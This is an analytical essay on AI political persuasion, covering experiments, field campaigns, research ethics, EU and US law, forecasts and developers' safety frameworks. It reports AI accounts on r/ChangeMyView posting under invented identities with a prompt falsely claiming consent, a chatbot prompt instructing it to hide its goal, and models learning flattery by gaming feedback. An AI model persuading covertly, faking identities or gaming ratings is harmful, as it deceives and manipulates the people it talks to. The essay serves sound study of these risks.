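Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Participants in an experiment give the AI their attention and treat it as a trusted source by default, and he thinks their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. The claim about attention is well supported. The claim about weakly held views is more doubtful, because AI's lead over humans held in nearly every subgroup that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, though they accept that people who would never choose to have such a conversation may respond differently.

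The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView also shows that laboratory persuasion can transfer, since the untuned models earned deltas far more often than ordinary users did. But the posters had asked for counterarguments, so the AI already had their attention. Together with the low reply rates to campaign texts, this suggests that most people outside the laboratory don't choose to listen to an AI, but that it can persuade people who do.

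Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, far below its results in the expert study. Part of the difference arises because Linch's definition of persuasion includes attracting attention, building relationships and influencing large audiences, none of which the expert study tested. A canvasser who can get strangers to stop, for example, has a skill that the AI hasn't demonstrated.

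But Linch also gives more weight to a general impression of AI's real-world effects than to the experiments, and those effects depend on how much people use AI to persuade as well as how persuasive it is. According to WNYC, the texting company Convos worked with ten campaigns in its first year and had signed up roughly half of the 100 campaigns it wanted in 2026. With so few users, even an excellent persuader would have little noticeable effect. The experiments are better evidence of what AI can do in a conversation, while the field evidence is better for estimating how much persuasion currently takes place.

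Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The AI's arguments cost almost nothing to produce, so most of the $48 to $75 must go to reaching people, which would explain why the saving is at most about half.

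Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree with this. They note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that conversations with a median length of 14 minutes are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Platforms can also keep AI accounts out by requiring users to verify their identity. The researchers and their critics therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest, and mostly about whether AI messages will reach people.

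### Training for people who can walk away

A campaign that texts strangers cares about the average effect on everyone it contacts, which is roughly

$$P(\text{reply}) \times \text{effect on those who reply}$$

In a paid experiment, the first factor is close to 1 whatever the model writes, because people stay for the money. A reward based on their ratings therefore teaches the model only about the second factor. It can't teach the model to write a first message that a busy person will answer, because everyone in the training data was paid to take part.

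There is more to gain from raising the reply rate, which training ignores, than from making the AI more persuasive. In the expert study, the AI's effect was about 1.6 times that of the elite debaters. Raising a reply rate from 1.7% to 5% would roughly triple the average effect across everyone contacted, if the extra people who replied were as easy to persuade as the others.

Messages that persuade people who are paid to stay in a conversation may even drive others away. The AI owed much of its lead to long, rapid messages full of facts, but the head of Convos told WNYC that the era of the long political text is over. His company advises campaigns and their bots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. A model trained on paid conversations would have learned almost the opposite. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to short messages, it did no better than a coached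 debater.

A developer could also train on replies, which arrive quickly. Detecting a 20% improvement on a 1.7% reply rate takes about 23,000 texts per version, so a campaign the size of the one in Wisconsin could compare more than 40 opening messages. But replies have the same weakness as advertising clicks. The opening that gets the most replies might do so by alarming or annoying people, who would then be harder to persuade.

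Owning a popular chatbot gives a developer access to users, but doesn't ensure that they will discuss a particular policy. Kalla's participants were already using the chatbot, but it could address the policy only after they mentioned it. A developer could reward the chatbot for steering conversations towards the policy, but users might notice and leave.

Measuring the final result in the field is much harder than counting replies. A 20% improvement in covert persuasion would change Kalla's result by 0.007 SD. Detecting that change would take about 112 times as many people as detecting a 20% improvement in the open conversation, and each comparison would require an eight-week wait. For a text campaign with an average effect of 0.2 pp, confirming that it worked would take about 94,000 survey answers from people who received the texts and as many from people who didn't. Nearly all the recipients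 would have ignored the texts, and many would probably ignore the survey too.

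## What do research ethics and the law allow?

The most direct way to measure how well an AI persuades people who didn't ask to hear from it is to test it on them without telling them. University researchers usually aren't allowed to do this, but companies routinely run experiments on users who don't know they are taking part.

### Consent, review and debriefing

Academic experiments on people normally require informed consent, meaning participants learn what the study involves and agree to it beforehand. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) at American universities, weighs the risks before the study begins. In a debriefing at the end, the researchers disclose what they held back from participants and correct any false information.

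These safeguards allow very large experiments. For the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from an Oxford ethics committee, a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute and MIT's committee on human subjects. All participants consented after reading that they might talk with an AI model, and all received a debriefing. Under these conditions, the researchers could train a reward model to persuade people about politics and tell one model to use fabricated information.

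People can agree to talk with an AI without knowing that it will try to change their minds. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reused the most effective prompt from these experiments and reports that the prompt also told the model not to reveal that goal.

The safeguards also affect the data. People who refuse consent aren't in it, and those who agree know that researchers will read their answers. An ethics committee may allow arguments about a congestion charge but not threats or invented tragedies, so a model can't learn from the ratings how well those would work. Repeated training is harder to review than a single experiment, because the committee has to approve it before anyone knows what later versions of the model will say.

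Debriefing mostly affects follow-up surveys. If a participant learns after the conversation that the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, a survey a month later measures the combined effect of the conversation and the explanation. The share of the effect that remained after a month in *Levers* may therefore underestimate how much would remain if participants were never told. The size of any underestimate is unknown because the study had no group without a debriefing.

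### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long experiment on more than 689,000 users without asking them, as Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* describes. That is about nine times the number of places in the *Levers* experiments. In their news feeds, some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts, so measuring the outcome required no questionnaire.

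People who saw less negativity used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. The largest differences were about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small takes about 39,000 people per group by the earlier formula, which is easy for Facebook and almost impossible for a university that pays its participants. The words people post are also only a proxy for how they feel.

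The study caused an outcry when it appeared in *PNAS* in June 2014. Critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's terms of service, and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Defenders replied that the experiment complied with Facebook's data policy, but Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) notes some doubt about whether the policy's research clauses were in effect at the time. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, said the company wanted to test the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out.

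Cornell University's review board decided that it didn't need to review the study because Kramer's Cornell co-author, Jeffrey Hancock, had seen only the results, not the data, according to the university's statement in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*. That may have been correct under the rules, but it let a university researcher help publish an experiment that no university had reviewed.

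Verma, the editor-in-chief of *PNAS*, published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

Researchers can avoid the problem by only observing, but this gives them weaker evidence about causes. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) studied the same question on Twitter without changing what anyone saw. Because the researchers couldn't assign posts at random, they used a statistical model to discount other explanations.

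### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The University of Zurich's experiment deceived people more directly. From November 2024 to March 2025, its AI-written comments appeared on r/ChangeMyView under 34 accounts that looked like ordinary users. For posts in the personalised condition, a model read up to 100 of the poster's past posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. This model's prompt falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

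Some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% adopted some identity. Many of these claims were milder, such as "I work in tech", but they were also false because a language model wrote the comments.

In the researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the AI's replies earned deltas three to six times as often as ordinary users' replies did; a delta is the forum's mark for a changed view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives final totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That is lower than any of the AI's rates in the draft, which counted each post once and left out deleted posts.

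The invented identities made the study unethical and also weaken its result. A poster may have given a delta because the argument was good, or because it seemed to come from someone who had lived through the problem. The comments Reddit later let the moderators release aren't labeled by condition, so outsiders can't fully separate these explanations.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes both sides of the dispute.

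The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. The draft adds that paid participants may behave differently when they know someone is observing them.

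Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell worried that users would stop trusting that they were talking to people, and the forum needs that trust to work. The moderators pointed out that they often help researchers who ask first, and that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented.

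The researchers are right that a label on every comment would have changed the experiment. But that doesn't explain why they didn't ask the moderators for permission. The only apparent reason is that the moderators would probably have refused. The study also didn't need false life stories, since comments without them would have better isolated the effect of the AI's arguments.

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The researchers had applied in April 2024 for a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully follow the platform's rules. This advice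 wasn't legally binding, and the researchers broke the platform's rules. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the personalisation went beyond what the committee had approved.

At first the university defended publication, saying the study had produced important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers apologised again, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

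The draft also says that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated. Reddit's systems, however, removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

### What people know changes the rating

Disclosure can change how persuasive a chatbot is, depending on what the chatbot discloses. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this in late July 2026 with 1,500 UK adults and 60 policy issues on which earlier conversations had been especially persuasive. All participants talked to the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for an assigned position.

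| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label had no detectable effect, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the goal and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). That disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which might annoy people more than the goal itself.

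The experiment had no control group that chatted about a neutral topic, so part of each shift may be regression to the mean. If 2 of the 12.6 points had nothing to do with persuasion, the disclosure would have removed nearly two thirds of the real effect instead of half.

A general warning can also reduce persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

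The 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how one weights the experiments and topics.

These results seem to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which a similar notice had no detectable effect. The difference in topic may explain this. A specific fact can settle a question about a conspiracy theory no matter who supplies it, while the newer experiments concerned political opinions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand say that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

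A warning could also change what people report more than what they believe. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them may not want to admit that it succeeded, and someone without a warning may exaggerate its effect to be polite. A follow-up survey a month later could help show which rating was closer to the person's settled opinion.

Disclosure weakens the training signal. If disclosure halves the effect of every version of a model, it also halves the differences between versions, and comparing them takes four times as many people. It could also change which version is most persuasive. A hard sell might work well on unsuspecting people but badly on people who have read the chatbot's instructions, and a model trained on the first group would learn the hard sell.

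Experiments with consent may therefore measure a different effect from that of covert persuasion, though not always a smaller one. Participants in *Levers* had agreed to a conversation but hadn't necessarily been told its purpose, so their ratings reflect both their willingness to talk and a partly hidden motive. A covert persuader hides its motive but may not have a willing audience, as in the eight-week chatbot experiment.

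### What the law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

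Ordinary persuasion is legal under this test. A chatbot that gives Maria accurate facts about traffic doesn't impair her decision, and the Act's preamble says that lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself. An AI that fakes a romance to get someone's savings would probably meet every condition of the ban. A chatbot that learns to flatter people because flattery gets good ratings is a harder case. The ban covers harmful effects as well as aims, and the European Commission's guidelines mention systems that learn manipulation by gaming human feedback during training, but a regulator would have to show significant harm.

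The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore use the second exemption to train a persuasion model against simulated listeners, but not to test that model on the public. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply to exempt research.

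Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. That disclosure made no difference in the July experiment. It might matter more on a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where users assumed the AI accounts were people. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and explain any targeting based on personal data, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* points out that this regulation doesn't govern chatbots. So EU law doesn't generally require a political chatbot to disclose its instructions, the kind of disclosure that worked.

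Data protection law may restrict training more than the AI Act does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal ethnicity, health or political opinions, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this includes data that let someone infer these traits. Storing a person's rating of a congestion charge with their name may therefore require their explicit consent or another legal basis. Researchers can sometimes use an exception for science if they adopt safeguards such as removing names, and the GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. The Zurich project inferred ethnicity and politics from people's posts, though Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own data protection law.

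The main US rules for research on people are the Common Rule, which is binding on research funded or conducted by most federal agencies. Many universities apply it to all their studies of people. It lets a review board waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. The Zurich researchers argued on similar grounds, though the rule didn't apply to them.

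According to UAMS, an American medical university, Facebook didn't have to follow the Common Rule because it was a private company. Most A/B tests also fall outside the rule because it defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that tests advertisements only to sell more of its own product isn't doing research by that definition. KevinMD (2014) argues that this creates odd incentives, since Facebook would have avoided the controversy if it had manipulated users' emotions for internal purposes and published nothing.

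Companies also have an incentive not to publish how they train on users' behavior. Meta's papers on training with clicks and hearts let outsiders examine the results, but a competitor that did the same training in secret would face less criticism. Companies still have to obey consumer protection and privacy laws, but these don't generally require an independent committee to approve an experiment before it begins.

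### Who the rules stop

The rules constrain universities most, but unevenly. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a survey in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review. Reading public posts is much less intrusive than replying to them under a false identity, but the Zurich case shows that a committee can object to an experiment without stopping it. The researchers lost their publication mainly because the forum and Reddit objected.

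Platforms face lighter limits on testing and have far more data. They can change a feed or a chatbot for millions of people under their terms of service and measure the result the same day. They can also keep other persuaders out, as Reddit did when it removed the Zurich accounts.

Fraud was illegal before AI, and scammers who ignore that law won't follow these rules or get their victims' consent either. Spam filters, account bans and models that refuse to help can still hinder them. Refusals may be the weakest of these safeguards because a model can't check what a user tells it. The Zurich prompt, for example, included the false claim that everyone had consented.

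## What should forecasts of AI persuasion assume?

In October 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman predicted, in a post that Tadepalli quotes, that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The forum commenters who think persuasion lacks fast feedback instead expect AI's persuasion skills to lag behind its skills in mathematics and programming.

These forecasts make different comparisons, so both would be right if AI surpassed people first at programming, then at persuasion and only later at everything else.

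Altman's forecast has already come true if "superhuman" means beating experts in a paid text conversation. In *Import AI 462*, Clark calls the results of the expert study definitive. But AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length, so its advantage comes partly from how much it can write in 15 minutes.

OpenAI's first safety framework set a much higher bar. Most of it dates to December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the first framework's highest level for persuasion, at which a model could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that goes against their interests. Current results are far from that level. In the expert study, 52% of the people who opposed a policy still didn't support it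 after talking with an AI, and supporting a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice.

Later forecasts are hard to score. Elon Musk predicted in October 2026 that super-persuasive superintelligences would win over many people at once, perhaps including him, but gave no date or measure. Tadepalli makes a more testable claim. He treats persuasion as a "fuzzy" task, meaning one that is hard to evaluate, and uses it to ask whether AI's progress on checkable tasks will spread to other fuzzy ones, such as AI research. He finds no AI persuasion in the real world, but this is weak evidence against such a spread because much of the gap he describes comes from people who never reply. Counting replies is one of the easiest checks in persuasion, so his evidence reveals little about the parts that are hard to evaluate.

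### Between a unit test and a clinical trial

Persuasion includes several tasks, some much easier to verify than others. The table scores signals from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on Wei's five properties and on validity, meaning how well the signal measures success at the task in the first column. The scores are rough judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Task | Signal | Agreed truth | Speed | Scalability | Low noise | Graded reward | Validity |
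|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a working function | Unit tests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sell a product | Advertising clicks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Get a stranger to answer | Replies to a text | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Obtain a password | Data entered in a phishing drill | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Get a petition signed | Signatures | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Change an opinion | Thumbs-up ratings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
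| Change an opinion | Simulated listener's rating | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Change an opinion | Archived forum deltas | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change an opinion | Rating just after a conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Change an opinion for good | Rating ten months later | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prolong patients' lives | Five-year clinical trial | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Adding up the scores in each row would be misleading. The simulated listener's total would be within a point of the unit tests' total, although its judgments of which arguments work agree only slightly with people's. A model trained hard on a signal with poor validity gets better at the wrong thing, and it does so faster if the signal is quick and easy to scale.

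Among the signals that come from people, ratings given just after a conversation are the least noisy. Detecting an improvement of about a fifth takes roughly 700 ratings per version, compared with 3,000 phishing emails, 23,000 campaign texts or, at a 1% click-through rate, 39,000 views of an advertisement. The advertisement views still cost far less than the ratings, because nobody has to pay the viewers.

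If a unit test takes one second, a 20-minute session with a persuadee takes 1,200 times as long. A rating after ten months takes about 22,000 times as long as that session, while a five-year drug trial takes only six times as long as the ten-month rating. Checking whether an opinion has changed for the moment is therefore much closer in speed to testing code than to testing a drug, but checking whether the change lasts is almost as slow as a drug trial.

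A forecast should say which of these tasks it concerns. If feedback were the only factor, we would expect progress to be fastest on clicks and replies, slower on immediate changes in opinion, and slowest on lasting changes. Immediate and lasting persuasion could still improve together if the methods with the largest immediate effects also have lasting effects. Nobody has tested this for similar versions of a model.

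### What a hundred times more compute would add

The simplest numerical forecast extends the line from the *Levers* experiments. Across models without persuasion training, persuasiveness rose by 1.59 pp for each tenfold increase in training compute, so the expected gain is

$$\Delta = 1.59 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}}\right) \text{ pp}$$

where C is the compute. A hundred times more compute would add about 3.2 pp, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.3. That would take the best unmodified model in those experiments from 11.8 to about 15 pp. Doubling its effect would take about 25 million times more compute, so on this line alone nobody should expect a sudden leap.

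A forecast based only on compute would have missed three other changes that made models more persuasive by just as much, without any extra compute for training on general text. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.15 pp, which on this line is equivalent to a 96-fold increase in compute. Selection by the reward model was equivalent to a 29-fold increase for the Llama models, and one paragraph of instructions to use facts and evidence was equivalent to a 28-fold increase.

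The line may also overestimate the gains in persuasion for leading models. Among commercial models, the slope was only 0.32 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, so a hundred times more compute would add 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 3.7.

People may simply not move much further in one short conversation. Three experiments asked UK adults similar questions about policies:

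- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 pp.
- The models in the expert study, which began in October 2025, moved them by 12.9 pp.
- GPT-5.6 Terra moved them by 12.6 points in July 2026, but without a control group, so the comparable figure is probably lower.

The prompts and issues differed, which could hide a change of a few points, but there is no sign of rapid growth in persuasiveness. Hacking ability, which a computer can check, did grow rapidly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The verifiability forecast predicts this contrast, but a ceiling on persuadability would also produce it, since an opinion scale stops at 100 and many people start near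 the top.

New training methods could push models above the line. No published experiment has used repeated, large-scale reinforcement learning with people's measured attitude change as the reward. AI could also automate some of the research. Clark describes a system from the startup Recursive that proposes an idea, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. Its developers expect such systems to do best when the goal is "well-defined, measurable, and quick enough to evaluate many times". A system like this could run experiments around the clock using feedback from advertising clicks or simulated listeners, but with real people it would spend most of its time waiting for conversations to end.

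Persuasion may also improve as a by-product of general ability. A model with broader knowledge, better search and fewer mistakes can offer more relevant facts, even if it is never rewarded for persuading. The gain between the two versions of GPT-4o may be an example. In the petition experiments, the effect on signing rose from 12.8 to 19.7 pp in six months with newer models, although the prompts changed too. That rise is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling on persuasion, and suggests that effects on actions may still grow even if effects on opinions don't.

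### Is a persuasive argument hard to find?

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, approaches the question through the theory of computation. A persuader has a collection of facts, F, and wants a listener to believe a claim, E, with at least probability p. The listener updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The problem is to decide whether some selection R of the facts achieves

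$$\pi(E \mid R) \geq p$$

where π is the listener's probability. Checking a proposed selection takes little work. Wojtowicz's theorem is that finding one is NP-hard, which means that every known method can, in the worst case, need a search that grows exponentially with the number of facts. The difficulty is that each fact can change the meaning of the others. Maria might be impressed that traffic fell by a fifth after another city introduced a congestion charge, until she hears that the city's largest factory closed that year.

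The published proof contains an error. It is meant to translate exact cover, a puzzle known to be hard, into a persuasion problem, but it assumes that if no element is common to all the sets in a group, then no two of them overlap. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} have no element common to all three, yet every pair overlaps.

The theorem can still be proved using a different problem. Suppose each fact removes some of the listener's doubts but also loses the persuader a little support, as when mentioning new buses reminds Maria how bad the present ones are. With suitable probabilities, the persuader has to remove every doubt using as few facts as possible. This is the set cover problem, which is also NP-hard.

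Reinforcement learning seems ideal for tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Answers are easy to check in the formal model only because all of the listener's beliefs are written down. No such list exists for a real person like Maria, so a trainer still has to talk to her and ask.

The theorem doesn't limit AI much either. It concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, for instance when each fact is a separate measurement and the persuader can report only the favourable ones. Real conversations are also short. There are about 273 million ways to choose 9 facts from 40, and a computer that checked a million a second against the formal listener would finish in under five minutes. With hundreds of facts, exhaustive search becomes impractical, and ten times more computing power lets it handle only about three more facts. But a persuader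 needs only a better selection than its rivals have, not the best one, and human rivals face the same search with less time and memory.

### How far honest persuasion could go

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI that understood what many people wanted could find such actions where no human would, including trades among several people. Binder therefore expects sufficiently intelligent models to persuade people at well above human level even if they use only honest persuasion, which sets a lower bound on their abilities.

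His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job carried almost no formal power. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. He persuaded senators to swap assignments so that they got committees they valued more, and they then owed him favours.

There is good reason to expect persuasion to improve even without a persuasion reward. One way to persuade people is to find a deal they will accept, which takes knowledge and planning that developers already train. Deals also provide a clear training signal, since the other side accepts or refuses. There is also evidence that honesty can be effective. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, it debunked conspiracy theories about as well as it did without that instruction.

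But the bound is high only where a good deal exists. The same instruction made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a fraudster who wants someone's savings has no honest case to make. Maria gains little from saying she supports or opposes a congestion charge, so the argument doesn't predict how far a chatbot could move her stated view. Johnson is also an imperfect example, because he had committee seats to offer, while a chatbot has only information unless somebody gives it more. Binder acknowledges that Johnson also cajoled and harassed people.

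Binder considers whether competition would limit such an AI, with rival market makers accepting smaller profits. He worries that a small lead could grow, because better deals bring money and influence that help the AI find more deals. Even if competition did limit the AI, it would reduce how much the persuader gains from each deal, not how many people accept. A forecast should therefore not assume that competition will limit persuasive ability.

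### How developers class the risk

AI companies' safety frameworks show which abilities the companies expect to become dangerous. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave five criteria for the risks the company would track: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

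Persuasion clearly meets the second criterion, because experiments with thousands of people measure it with known margins of error. It fits the last criterion worst, since most of the measured change in political opinions fades within months. Thezvi found OpenAI's case for the removal unconvincing and argued that the company must still respond itself, even if society also needs to.

Harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI defines three capability tiers for cyberattacks and three for chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

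The Preparedness Framework is due for revision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans to strengthen monitoring, alignment and security, but doesn't mention persuasion.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the other direction, introducing a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's removal. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures that harm against a world without generative AI and calls the threshold exploratory.

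The April 2026 version raised the recommended protection for such a model's weights to a level meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It was still the newest version in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google argues against costlier security, saying the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

Google tests for manipulation with real people. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or a model explicitly instructed to do so (Google DeepMind, 2026). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) records that Google also assessed its newest model against the threshold.

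Tests before release can show whether a model changes beliefs, but the threshold also requires severe harm, which depends on how many people listen. Monitoring after release can help assess that, but only once people are already talking to the model, and a company can't monitor copies of an open model on other people's computers. OpenAI prefers monitoring to testing before release, which gives it less warning that a model can change beliefs.

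### Which results would separate the forecasts

The most useful evidence would come from repeating the same test on each new generation of models, with the same issues, the same instructions and a neutral control group. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point between two models would take about 3,800 people per model, or £15,000 in participant pay per model at the *Levers* rate. If persuasiveness stayed flat while programming ability kept improving, the forecast of an early, dramatic leap in persuasion would look much less plausible.

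A plateau in persuasiveness could mean that models lack good feedback or that people can't be persuaded much further. To tell which, a developer could train one copy of a model on measured attitude change for several cycles, give another copy the same amount of ordinary training, and test both on new people. If only the first copy rose well above the plateau, the lack of feedback was the obstacle. If neither improved, a limit on how far people can be persuaded would be the better explanation. If both improved by similar amounts, the gains came from general ability, and feedback on persuasion matters less than the verifiability forecast assumes.

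Repeating the contest against expert humans, with AI held to human speed and length, would test a different part of Altman's forecast. AI and experts currently tie under those conditions. A clear win for AI would show that it chooses and uses arguments better than people do, as well as producing more of them.

To test persuasion outside the laboratory, a campaign could randomly assign voters to receive texts from an AI, texts from human volunteers or nothing, then survey everyone a month later, including those who never replied. If the AI got more replies than the volunteers but changed no more opinions, it would have learned to get replies, which are easy to check, without becoming more persuasive than the volunteers. Testing Binder's argument would require real deals, with an AI and a skilled human negotiator each trying to arrange trades among the same kinds of people. Researchers could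 count the accepted offers immediately, but they would also have to ask participants some weeks later whether they were still glad they had agreed.
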